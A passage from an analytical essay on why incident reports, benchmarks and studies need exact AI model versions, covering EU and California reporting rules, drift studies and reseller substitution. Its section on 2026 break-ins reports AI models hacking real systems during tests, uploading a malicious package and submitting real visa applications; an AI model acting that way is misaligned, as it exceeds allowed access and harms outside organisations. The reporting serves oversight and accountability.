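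*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the nine items. The fourth is "the model involved in the serious incident". Others include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and, eventually, a root cause analysis with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

Developers have to name the model in their first report, and the deadline for that depends on what happened:

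- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

They then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If they don't know something at first, they must record that it is missing. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain version, because the gap stays visible and the developer has to return to it.

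The phrase "the model involved" is too vague, because a developer can answer "GPT-4o" and nothing in act legal's list requires the snapshot. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes its fields as matching the information in Commitment 9, so the template probably asks for the model in equally general terms. The AI Office may be able to narrow the answer down using the Model Reports that the Code also requires, or it can ask the developer.

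According to act legal, the template also lacks a clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. If a developer reports one model version and later discovers that it was another, officials might not be able to tell which report replaced the other.

### California's four questions

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the office's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a frontier model. None of these items requires the developer to identify the model.

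The list is a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, but the office's page about the system, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't list the portal's questions. A developer normally has 15 days to report and may file an amended report if it learns more later.

The public probably won't learn the version even when a developer supplies it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers California politics, reported that members of the legislature and the governor could see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, but the law requires it to combine the incidents and anonymise them. Such a summary could hardly name a model version, so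 evaluators couldn't use it to find test results for the version involved.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models that cover incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

The federal government is designing its own reporting process. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force announced in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of working out how. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, so a federal form with a version field could meet both state and federal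 requirements.

### Why public databases rarely hold the version

Under the reporting laws, the companies most likely to know the model version submit information, much of which stays confidential. Anyone can read the public databases, but their entries mostly repeat what journalists have written.

A second paper by Agarwal and Nene (2025), *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, listed the main sources of reports in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. All the main sources it listed were news outlets, led by The Guardian with 143 reports, The Verge with 95 and The New York Times with 94. In July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues examined nine incident collections, including the OECD's, which had more than 16,600 entries, and also found that most of them rely on press articles rather than reports from the organisations involved.

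Journalists write about products because those are what their readers and the victims recognise. Two of the AIAAIC entries that Agarwal and Nene examined are headlined "ChatGPT 'goes crazy', speaks gibberish" and "Microsoft Copilot generates fake Putin comments on Navalny death". A user who saw either answer could not easily have found out which snapshot produced it, and a reporter who called the company might have received only a general statement.

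Sometimes the people filing a report don't know who deployed the system. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database listed the deployer as "unknown" for 23 of 657 incidents. Only Tesla, Facebook and Google were listed more often.

Collections that take reports directly from the people who found a problem can be more exact. Bieringer and colleagues marked three of the nine collections as containing reproducible incidents, and all three accept submissions from registered users. These three cover security flaws or prompts that make a language model misbehave. Someone who submits a report to them has usually been testing the model on purpose, much as an evaluator would.

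Nobody appears to have published a count of how many entries in any incident database name a model version. The count can't be inferred from a database's list of fields, because descriptions and linked articles may give versions even when there is no field for them, and many entries in a version field may contain only "ChatGPT". A researcher could do the count fairly easily for the AI Incident Database, which releases a weekly copy of its data. Until someone does, the claim that incident reports rarely identify the version rests on where the reports come from, which is a good reason to expect a low figure but not enough to estimate it.

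### How exactly people named the models in the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. The companies had run or commissioned the tests, so they should have been able to identify the models exactly, but the public accounts vary a good deal in how precisely they identify them.

Anthropic was the most specific about which model was involved. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems that they had been told were simulated. In one case it names Claude Mythos 5 as the model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's August headline, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, gives only the developer. The Indian Express's September headline,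 *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, also gives the model family. Headlines are less exact than the articles below them, but most people remember the headline, and a database editor sees it first.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident in October. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form couldn't load it, found the real form on the State Department's website, and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer's account describes the model as "an AI model it was testing". The applications were submitted in May and August, and a company that releases new versions every few weeks could have tested more than one in that time. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether the same model made the mistake in both months or a later one repeated it.

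During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 didn't apply to the incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

SB 53's definition of an incident helps explain the difference. If someone gains access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model's use of deception against its own developer if it significantly raises the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside all of these categories. OpenAI had no duty to file a report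 in California, so the question of how precisely to name the model never arose there.

Incidents during testing are also hard to match to a registry entry. A developer may test many internal versions of a model before releasing one, and the name "Claude Mythos 5" doesn't show whether the tested version was the one customers later received. McKernon and colleagues' registry requires an entry only before public release, so a version that never left the laboratory might have no code to put in the report. The developer would have to identify that version by an internal name or a checksum of the weights, and state which public release, if any, came from it.

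### When the developer doesn't know either

The developer may not know which model version was involved in an incident, even though it is the obvious party to ask. One of the most serious incidents of 2026 shows this.

During the US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings.

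In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

An incident database could list Palantir as the alleged developer of the system and the US military as its deployer, but it couldn't responsibly go further. The model family is known only from press reports, the version isn't public, and it is unclear whether the model contributed to the choice of target. If the military kept logs, they are probably the only record that could resolve these questions. Entering a precise version would mislead readers by suggesting that someone had established the model's involvement.

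Who can identify the version therefore depends on who ran the model:

| How people used the model | Who can usually identify the version |
|---|---|
| In the developer's own chatbot | The developer |
| In another company's product, through an API | That company, if it logged the name of the model that answered; otherwise the developer, from its record of where the alias pointed |
| On a customer's private or classified system | The customer |
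| As an open model on someone's own machine | Whoever ran it, or an investigator who recovers the files |

### Whether a form should insist on the version

Sidhu and colleagues' template marks the model's name and version with a star, which seems to mean they are compulsory. A parent whose child received dangerous advice from a chatbot can describe the conversation but probably can't name the model version. If the form won't accept a report without it, the parent may give up, and the database would lose the report.

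Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that a company may not notice some harms until someone complains, especially harms spread thinly across many users. They also found little research on how to help reporters with limited technical knowledge.

Bieringer and colleagues had a milder form of the problem with professionals. Early readers called their scheme bureaucratic and complained that it asked for things the reporter wouldn't know or wouldn't want to share outside the company. In response, the researchers stressed that organisations can drop any question. Neither group measured how many people abandon a form because of a technical question.

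A compulsory field can also do harm when people fill it in. Someone who doesn't know the model but has to enter one may type "GPT-4" because they have heard of it. A wrong version is worse than a blank field because it attaches the incident to a model that had nothing to do with it, and later readers have no reason to doubt it.

Reporters using the template can tick "known", "estimated" or "unknown" for dates and for the number of people affected. Sidhu and colleagues make this a general principle for first reports, but the template has no such boxes for the version. Adding them would take one line. The template also asks whether the reporter is a developer, a deployer, a user or someone else, so an online form could require the version only from developers and deployers.

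Supporters of a version field can then argue that the reporter never needed to supply it. The company can work it out later from the time of the incident and the user's account:

1. The reporter names the product, gives the date and time as closely as possible, and privately adds an account name or a link to the conversation.
2. The company that runs the product finds the request in its logs and reads off the name of the model that answered.
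3. If the log contains only an alias, the developer checks which version the alias pointed to at that moment.
4. The company sends a follow-up report under the same incident number, and the database adds the version with a note of who supplied it.

Often the date alone would be enough to identify the model version. If someone reported an alarming answer that GPT-4o gave in ChatGPT on 27 April 2025, OpenAI could tell that it almost certainly came from the overly agreeable update, which was live from 25 to 29 April. For an answer on 25 April, OpenAI might also need to know which account received it, because an update can reach some users hours before others. The account details need not be published, just as Agarwal and Nene's proposed database keeps the submitter's name and email address out of the published record.

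This reply is largely convincing for reports that go to a regulator. The EU's Code requires updates and a final report, and developers who follow it must keep their documentation for at least five years. California's law is weaker because it allows developers to amend a report but doesn't require them to. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies log version identifiers continuously and keep a dated record of every update and every change to the safety filters or the tools a model can use. With these records, a company could still answer a question about dates long after it had deleted the conversations.

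The reply is much less convincing for public databases, because nobody has to answer questions from their volunteers and editors. A company that expects a lawsuit may prefer not to confirm that its model was involved. The volunteers and editors could still send each company a standard request and publish the result, including "no reply". Regulators who want better public records could require providers to answer such requests with just the model version.

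Incidents involving open models are the hardest to tie to an exact version. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that covers these models as well as the products of the largest developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. This worm changes its strategy from one device to the next. If a criminal released one like it, investigators would have no provider to ask and no account to look up, so they would have to recover the model's files from a machine that had run it. A checksum of those files could then identify the weights more exactly than most reporting forms do today.

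## What is lost when the version is missing

An evaluation or incident report that leaves out the version is less useful to readers when the versions sold under one name behave differently. Researchers have had evidence since 2023 that versions can differ a great deal, but they disagree about what the differences mean.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many GPT-4 users were convinced that it had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models were told to think step by step and decide whether each number in a set of 500 primes and 500 composites was prime.

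| Model | Accuracy in March | Accuracy in June |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 did hardly better than guessing, which would score about 50%. It called about 99% of the numbers composite, including nearly all the primes. It had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version scored only 59.6% without the instruction to think step by step, so most of its advantage came from following an instruction that the June version ignored.

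GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at this task in March but much worse in June, so a paper that named only the model families could have correctly reported either result.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't tell from the last digit that a number was composite.

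The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Neither really checked. The March version would list the primes it needed to divide by and then say, without doing the division, that none was a factor. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the update had changed the model's usual guess and that the paper gave no evidence of a lost ability. They distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt.

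They had a similar objection to the coding test. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it wouldn't run exactly as the model wrote it. The June version often added text around the code, so it lost marks even where the code may have been correct.

The revised paper deals with only part of this criticism. Chen and colleagues added composite numbers but drew them at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, so more than half are even, and the March version could easily recognise even numbers. Its 84% accuracy probably combines easy composites that it recognised with harder numbers that it guessed were prime, which would make both sets of results correct.

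Narayanan and Kapoor thought the changes could still cause problems. A product built on GPT-4 can break if the model starts adding text to its code, even if it has lost no ability, and research that uses the model becomes hard to repeat. But their distinction between ability and behavior helps show which results become least reliable when the version is missing. A finding that one GPT-4 snapshot could solve a problem, given the right prompt, may well hold for the next one, but a figure for how often it refuses, flatters the user or follows a format is much less likely to hold.

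### What later tests found

Recent models show the same mixture of changes. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. OpenAI gives these models different names, so the changes weren't hidden, but a paper that reported only "GPT-5" would combine their results. The table shows the changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

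| Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A question counted as reliably better or worse only if the model's success rate on it changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Xu and Wu tested this rule by shuffling the model labels 1,000 times, and the rule produced almost no false changes. Even where the average hardly moved, the newer model was reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others.

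The instruction test supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. When Xu and Wu used a looser scoring method that allows small differences in format, the fall of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04. The newer model was just as good at the substance but worse at the exact format. Formatting doesn't explain the fall in mathematics, where almost every answer was readable. That fall could still be a change in behaviour, because the researchers tested the models only at medium reasoning effort.

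Much larger changes can happen behind an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT's models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The study tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared it with results from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts, which came from an existing benchmark. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, but in October helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar margin.

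Fourteen conversations are too few to give an exact ratio, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Differences in how the two groups ran the test probably didn't cause it either, because `chatgpt-4o-latest` behaved about the same on both dates. Someone who read only that "GPT-5" encouraged delusions, or only that it didn't, couldn't tell which period the finding described.

Other evidence is more mixed. Chen and colleagues report that *ChatLog*, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time in 2023, found mostly small shifts of under 5% on common benchmarks. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months as they predicted an electronic property of materials, and found that the size of their errors changed greatly within one day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed an endpoint. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that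 a Claude model's behaviour drifted under a fixed name, so even a fixed name isn't complete protection.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed several studies of drift in commercial models and found that none stated how small a change it could detect. A study that finds no drift may therefore have missed some. Large changes are easier to establish. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated the same questions to the same version, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, far too little to explain a fall of 33 points.

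### An attempt to rerun 85 software engineering papers

Drift is one of many possible reasons why researchers can't repeat each other's results. An October 2025 study by software engineering researchers helps to separate these reasons. They examined 85 papers that used language models, from two leading conferences in 2024, and tried to rerun the experiments in those that used OpenAI's models and had shared their code and data.

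| Stage | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Used OpenAI's models and shared materials | 18 |
| Complete enough to rerun | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Most of the 85 papers dropped out because they shared no code or data (35) or shared materials too incomplete to repair (15). Only eight named no model, referring just to "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

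The researchers also listed what went wrong with the 18 papers they tried to rerun, 13 of which never ran properly. Retired models were a problem in three of the 13, but each also had at least one other fault, such as broken code or a withdrawn programming interface. The other ten failed for reasons unrelated to the model, including missing files, poor instructions and software packages with no version number. Ten of the 18 papers had no exact model version in their code, but the researchers didn't list this as an obstacle because they could choose a version and carry on.

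This is fairly strong evidence that missing model versions are not the main reason such studies can't be rerun. A study that named the exact snapshot but shared no code would have been about as hard to rerun.

The missing version caused more trouble once a study was running, because the researchers then had to interpret a different result. One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 translated Python code correctly into other languages 79.9% of the time. The paper didn't specify a snapshot, so the researchers used `gpt-4-0613`. In 15 attempts, the success rate never exceeded 56%.

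Random variation can't explain such a large and steady gap. The original experiment may have used a different snapshot. The researchers also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, which could have caused the gap. The original result might also have been wrong. If the paper had named `gpt-4-0613`, the researchers could have set aside the first explanation and looked harder at the other two.

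The other four reruns point in different directions:

- For a paper on summarising code, none of the results that the researchers could still test matched. The paper gave no snapshot of GPT-3.5.
- For a paper on writing search patterns, 5 of 26 results matched. The paper named the June 2023 version, but its code didn't, and the researchers used a later one.
- For a paper on finding security flaws, about two thirds of the results matched, although it named no snapshot.
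- For a paper on reading computer logs, 25 of 32 results matched and most of the rest were close. Its code did fix the version.

The best match came from a study with a fixed version, but the next best came from a study without a fixed version. The researchers found no link between naming the version and reproducing the result, but five studies are far too few to reveal a link unless it is very strong.

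### A named version can still disappear

Even when authors name the exact version, the provider may withdraw it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) checked whether anyone could repeat his own study. He had tested whether open models on a commercial hosting service gave the same answer each time they were asked to pick out the rules and conditions in a written prompt. He took the main measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models he had named.

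| Role in the study | Models named | Withdrawn by 17 August |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the published ranking | 8 | 4 |
| Tried but not ranked | 2 | 2 |
| Tried as substitutes | 5 | 4 |

The service removed the ten models in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July. One of them, `gemma3:12b`, had come second in the ranking.

All 27 of Sarkar's attempts to get a result from `deepseek-v3.1:671b`, one of the lost models, failed, and he concluded in an earlier version of the study that the model was inaccessible. He withdrew that conclusion after noticing that his program timed out after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for a model that reasons at length. Without the model, he cannot find out whether the time limit caused the failures.

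Sarkar could still recheck much of the study because he had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. He writes that half the paper would be impossible to test with only summary tables. Saved outputs let other people look for mistakes in the scoring and analysis, but they don't let anyone ask the model a new question.

The loss is less permanent for open models than for closed ones. Someone with the right files can still run `gemma3:12b` on their own hardware, though with a different serving configuration. A checksum could confirm that the files are the right ones.

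Only the provider can bring back an old version of a closed model. OpenAI kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for years, although Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in 2023 that it kept snapshots for just a few months. OpenAI then scheduled that version's shutdown for 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and the shutdown of the June version, `gpt-4-0613`, for 23 October, according to its *Deprecation notice*. If OpenAI kept to those dates, outsiders can no longer repeat the test with prime numbers, the work criticizing it, or the 2025 rerun of the translation study, which used `gpt-4-0613`.

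A retired version's name still lets readers match results from the same version. Researchers would also need the exact name to request the right model if OpenAI ever gave them access to old ones. OpenAI describes a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so the company could still have the weights.

### Combining studies of "GPT-4"

A missing version also causes trouble for people who never run a model themselves. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate, of general-purpose language models in mental health care. Among other things, it estimates the models' sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies. It combines four studies under the name GPT-4 and four under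 GPT-3.5, and the GPT-4 group had the higher sensitivity.

In October 2026, the journal published a letter of objection, *Same Name, Moving Target*, in which Zhang (2026) argues that "GPT-4" covered more than one intervention during the review period, November 2022 to March 2026. The name could mean the March, June or November 2023 snapshot, or a later GPT-4o release. The model was even harder to identify in studies that reported only "ChatGPT", because OpenAI added GPT-4o to the free version in May 2024. Zhang writes that the combined estimate "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy."

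Johnson and colleagues reply that this is normal in health research, where the treatments in a meta-analysis are rarely identical. They describe their estimate as an average over closely related models and agree that nobody should read it as the performance of one stable model. They also correct Zhang's claim that the review didn't collect test dates. The review's appendix has a date field for every study, with a note where the original authors gave no date.

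The reply is a good defence of averaging results across versions, but a weaker defence of not recording which version produced each result. A review of antidepressants may combine several drugs, but each trial names its drug and dose, so a doctor who prescribes only one of them can look up the trials of that drug. A doctor whose hospital uses one snapshot of GPT-4 can't do the same if the studies don't identify their snapshots.

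It is unclear how much this affected the review's figures. The letter's main evidence is GPT-4's fall in accuracy on prime numbers, which does little to show whether the snapshots differ at recognising depression. The results varied a good deal between studies, but so did the patients, prompts and tasks, and Johnson and colleagues rightly say the statistics can't separate these causes. With four studies in each group, even perfect reporting would have left only one or two per snapshot.

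Zhang suggests that reviewers repeat the calculation without the studies that give no version, to see whether the answer changes, and use publication dates to rule out later snapshots. The reply doesn't take up the first suggestion, and Johnson and colleagues chose not to infer missing details. Their caution is sensible for the main analysis, but a separate table of possible versions would have done no harm.

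The reviewers do accept the letter's other main point. Their abstract reported that GPT-4 had the higher sensitivity without mentioning that nobody had tested the difference. In their reply, they state that the higher sensitivity isn't evidence that GPT-4 was better.

### Whether the assessed model is the one that failed

A missing version makes a research result hard to interpret, and after a serious incident it can leave officials unable to decide whether a company broke its commitments. For example, developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must report incidents. They must also write a Model Report for the AI Office before they release a model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's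 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Two of the Code's rules deal with changes between versions. Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the versions that are on the market or about to be, including any differences in their risks and safeguards. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report when it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The examples include a serious incident and a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. (The Code thus treats later training as a possible source of new capabilities, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023 expected it mainly to bring out or suppress existing ones.)

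If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If it learns of a problem in some other way, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both.

Suppose a developer assesses a model in March and releases it, then releases changed versions under the same name in the following months. In September, the model helps someone to carry out a serious cyberattack. What the AI Office should investigate depends on which version the attacker used:

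| Version involved | What the AI Office needs to find out |
|---|---|
| The one that the developer assessed in March | Why the assessment missed or accepted the danger |
| A later one with a material change and a new assessment | Whether the new assessment was good enough |
| A later one with a material change and no new assessment | Whether the developer broke Measure 7.6 |
| A later one with a change that the developer considered minor | Whether the change really was minor, or the fault was already there in March |

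If the incident report names only the model family, officials can't tell which of these cases applies. A developer could point to the March assessment as proof that it had been careful, even though it had never assessed the version that failed. Or officials might blame a recent update for a fault that the original version also had, and accept a return to that version as the remedy.

The Model Report's list of versions should help, but the Code doesn't clearly require a dated record of every release. The changelog it calls for includes version numbers and dates, but these are for the Model Report, not the model. A developer that considers a change to the model too small to affect the risks may therefore not record it in the report.

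A short-lived version could also be withdrawn before officials have read about it. A developer has five business days, and sometimes longer, to send the AI Office an updated report after confirming the update, and the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o lasted only four days.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* warns in its introduction that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer hears of it, and concludes that developers need to keep records beforehand.

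### How missing versions distort incident rates

Officials and researchers may also want to know whether a new version is more dangerous than the old one. In this invented example, a company has released two versions of a chatbot under the same name:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 10 million | 2 million | 12 million |
| Incidents | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 1 | 15 | 3.3 |

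If no report names the version, people can calculate only the combined rate of 3.3 per million. That is more than three times the true rate for version 1 and less than a quarter of the true rate for version 2. The combined rate will also rise as more people move to version 2, and the company might blame the rise on its users or on greater press attention when the cause is a fault in the update.

Naming the version in some of the reports helps, but it can create a new error. Suppose that the company starts to display the version on the screen shortly before it releases version 2. Only a tenth of the reports about version 1 name it, compared with six tenths of those about version 2. An analyst who counts only the reports that name a version will find this:

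| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports that name the version | 1 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Apparent incidents per million sessions | 0.1 | 9 |
| True incidents per million sessions | 1 | 15 |

Both rates are too low, and version 2 appears to be 90 times as dangerous as version 1 when it is really 15 times as dangerous. Sharing out the other reports in the same proportions would still leave the ratio at 90.

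An analyst can still compare the two versions by counting the reports with no version. There are 21 of them, and in the most favourable case for version 2, all 21 concern version 1. Version 1 would then have 22 incidents, or 2.2 per million sessions, and version 2 would have 18, or 9 per million. Version 2's incident rate is therefore at least four times as high, whatever the missing versions turn out to be. This calculation is possible only if the database publishes the reports marked "version unknown".

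It won't always give an answer. If the shares were the other way round, six reports would name version 1, three would name version 2, and 31 would name neither. Version 1 could then have anything from 0.6 to 3.7 incidents per million sessions and version 2 anything from 1.5 to 17, so an analyst couldn't tell which version was worse.

Calculating any of these rates also requires knowing how many sessions each version handled. Even complete incident reports can't provide that number. For a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, the provider would have to publish the number.

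## Whether the model behind a name is the one that was registered or tested

A version name on a score or an incident report is useful only if it identifies the right model. A developer may publish a score for a version that it never releases, a reseller may advertise one model and serve another, and an honest provider may change the model behind a name without telling anyone. Any of these can mislead even an evaluator who follows every reporting checklist.

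### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave the model a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score was high enough for second place, but it came from what Meta called "an experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which LMArena tested a few days later.

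| | Version ranked at launch | Version released |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental` | `Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct` |
| Place on LMArena | 2nd | 32nd (12 April) |
| Available to download | No | Yes |

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena can adjust its ranking for length and formatting, but this moved it only to fifth, so the adjusted ranking gave little indication of how the released version would do. The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score.

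In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The model's name was quite exact and included a date, but readers had no plain statement that the released model was a different one.

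Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports both remarks and adds that LeCun had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem went beyond one model. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and found no guarantee that a ranked version matched the one in the developer's public API. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models, but the Maverick case shows that the policy could fail. Neither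 side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on it.

The rules that LMArena (2025) issued in May require a listed model to have public weights, a public API or a widely accessible public service. A company that offers another developer's model must also keep its endpoint fixed to one version while the model is listed. The rules don't require this of a developer's own endpoint, so an alias there can still move to a new version unless LMArena itself dates the entry, as it did for `chatgpt-4o-latest`.

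A leaderboard that accepted only models with registry codes would have rejected the unreleased version of Maverick, because it would have had no code.

### Seventeen unofficial services in 187 papers

Researchers in China, Russia and Iran can't buy access to OpenAI's API directly, and others find the official prices too high. Unofficial services resell access to both groups without saying where they get it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code researchers published with their papers and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

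Among papers from two 2024 conferences, 92 projects used a language model's API, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial service. A service's address in the code doesn't show which published results came through it, but more than a fifth of the projects is too many to ignore.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the services, each on eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent the same questions to the unofficial endpoint and the developer's own, with the same settings, and averaged three runs. The gaps ranged from negligible to enormous:

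| Model and test | Service | Difference from the official endpoint |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical exam questions | All three | About −47 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, legal reasoning | All three | −40 to −43 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition mathematics | A | −40 points |
| Average of eight models, mathematics and science | E | −2.6 points |
| GPT-5 mini, graduate-level science | E | +1.2 points |

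On the medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the unofficial services.

The researchers also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of chosen questions. (This is unrelated to the system fingerprint that OpenAI returns.) At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers looked most like those of a different model. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Other mismatches were less serious. For example, two services seemed to serve the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who asked for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though one of them charged about seven times the official price.

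Fingerprinting errors can't explain most of these results. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. A 3% false alarm rate would produce, on average, fewer than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints.

The worst scores came from three services that passed the fingerprint test and appeared to be running the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a correct model name did not guarantee good results for users. The researchers suggest that the services may have turned down the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were so close together that the services may share a supplier or a technical fault.

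These measurements cover three services, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend them to the other 14. They still weaken every count of papers that name a version, because a paper can give a dated snapshot, every setting and the test date even though a different model answered the questions. In radiology, 27.6% of studies gave an exact version, so at most 27.6% gave the right one.

Authors can reduce the problem by saying where they bought access. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the endpoint's full address, the claimed version, the date and the price tier, and keeping the raw responses. Knowing the platform helps a reader judge whether to believe the model name, so the platform information missing from Every Eval Ever matters more than it first appears to.

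### Honest providers that change what they run

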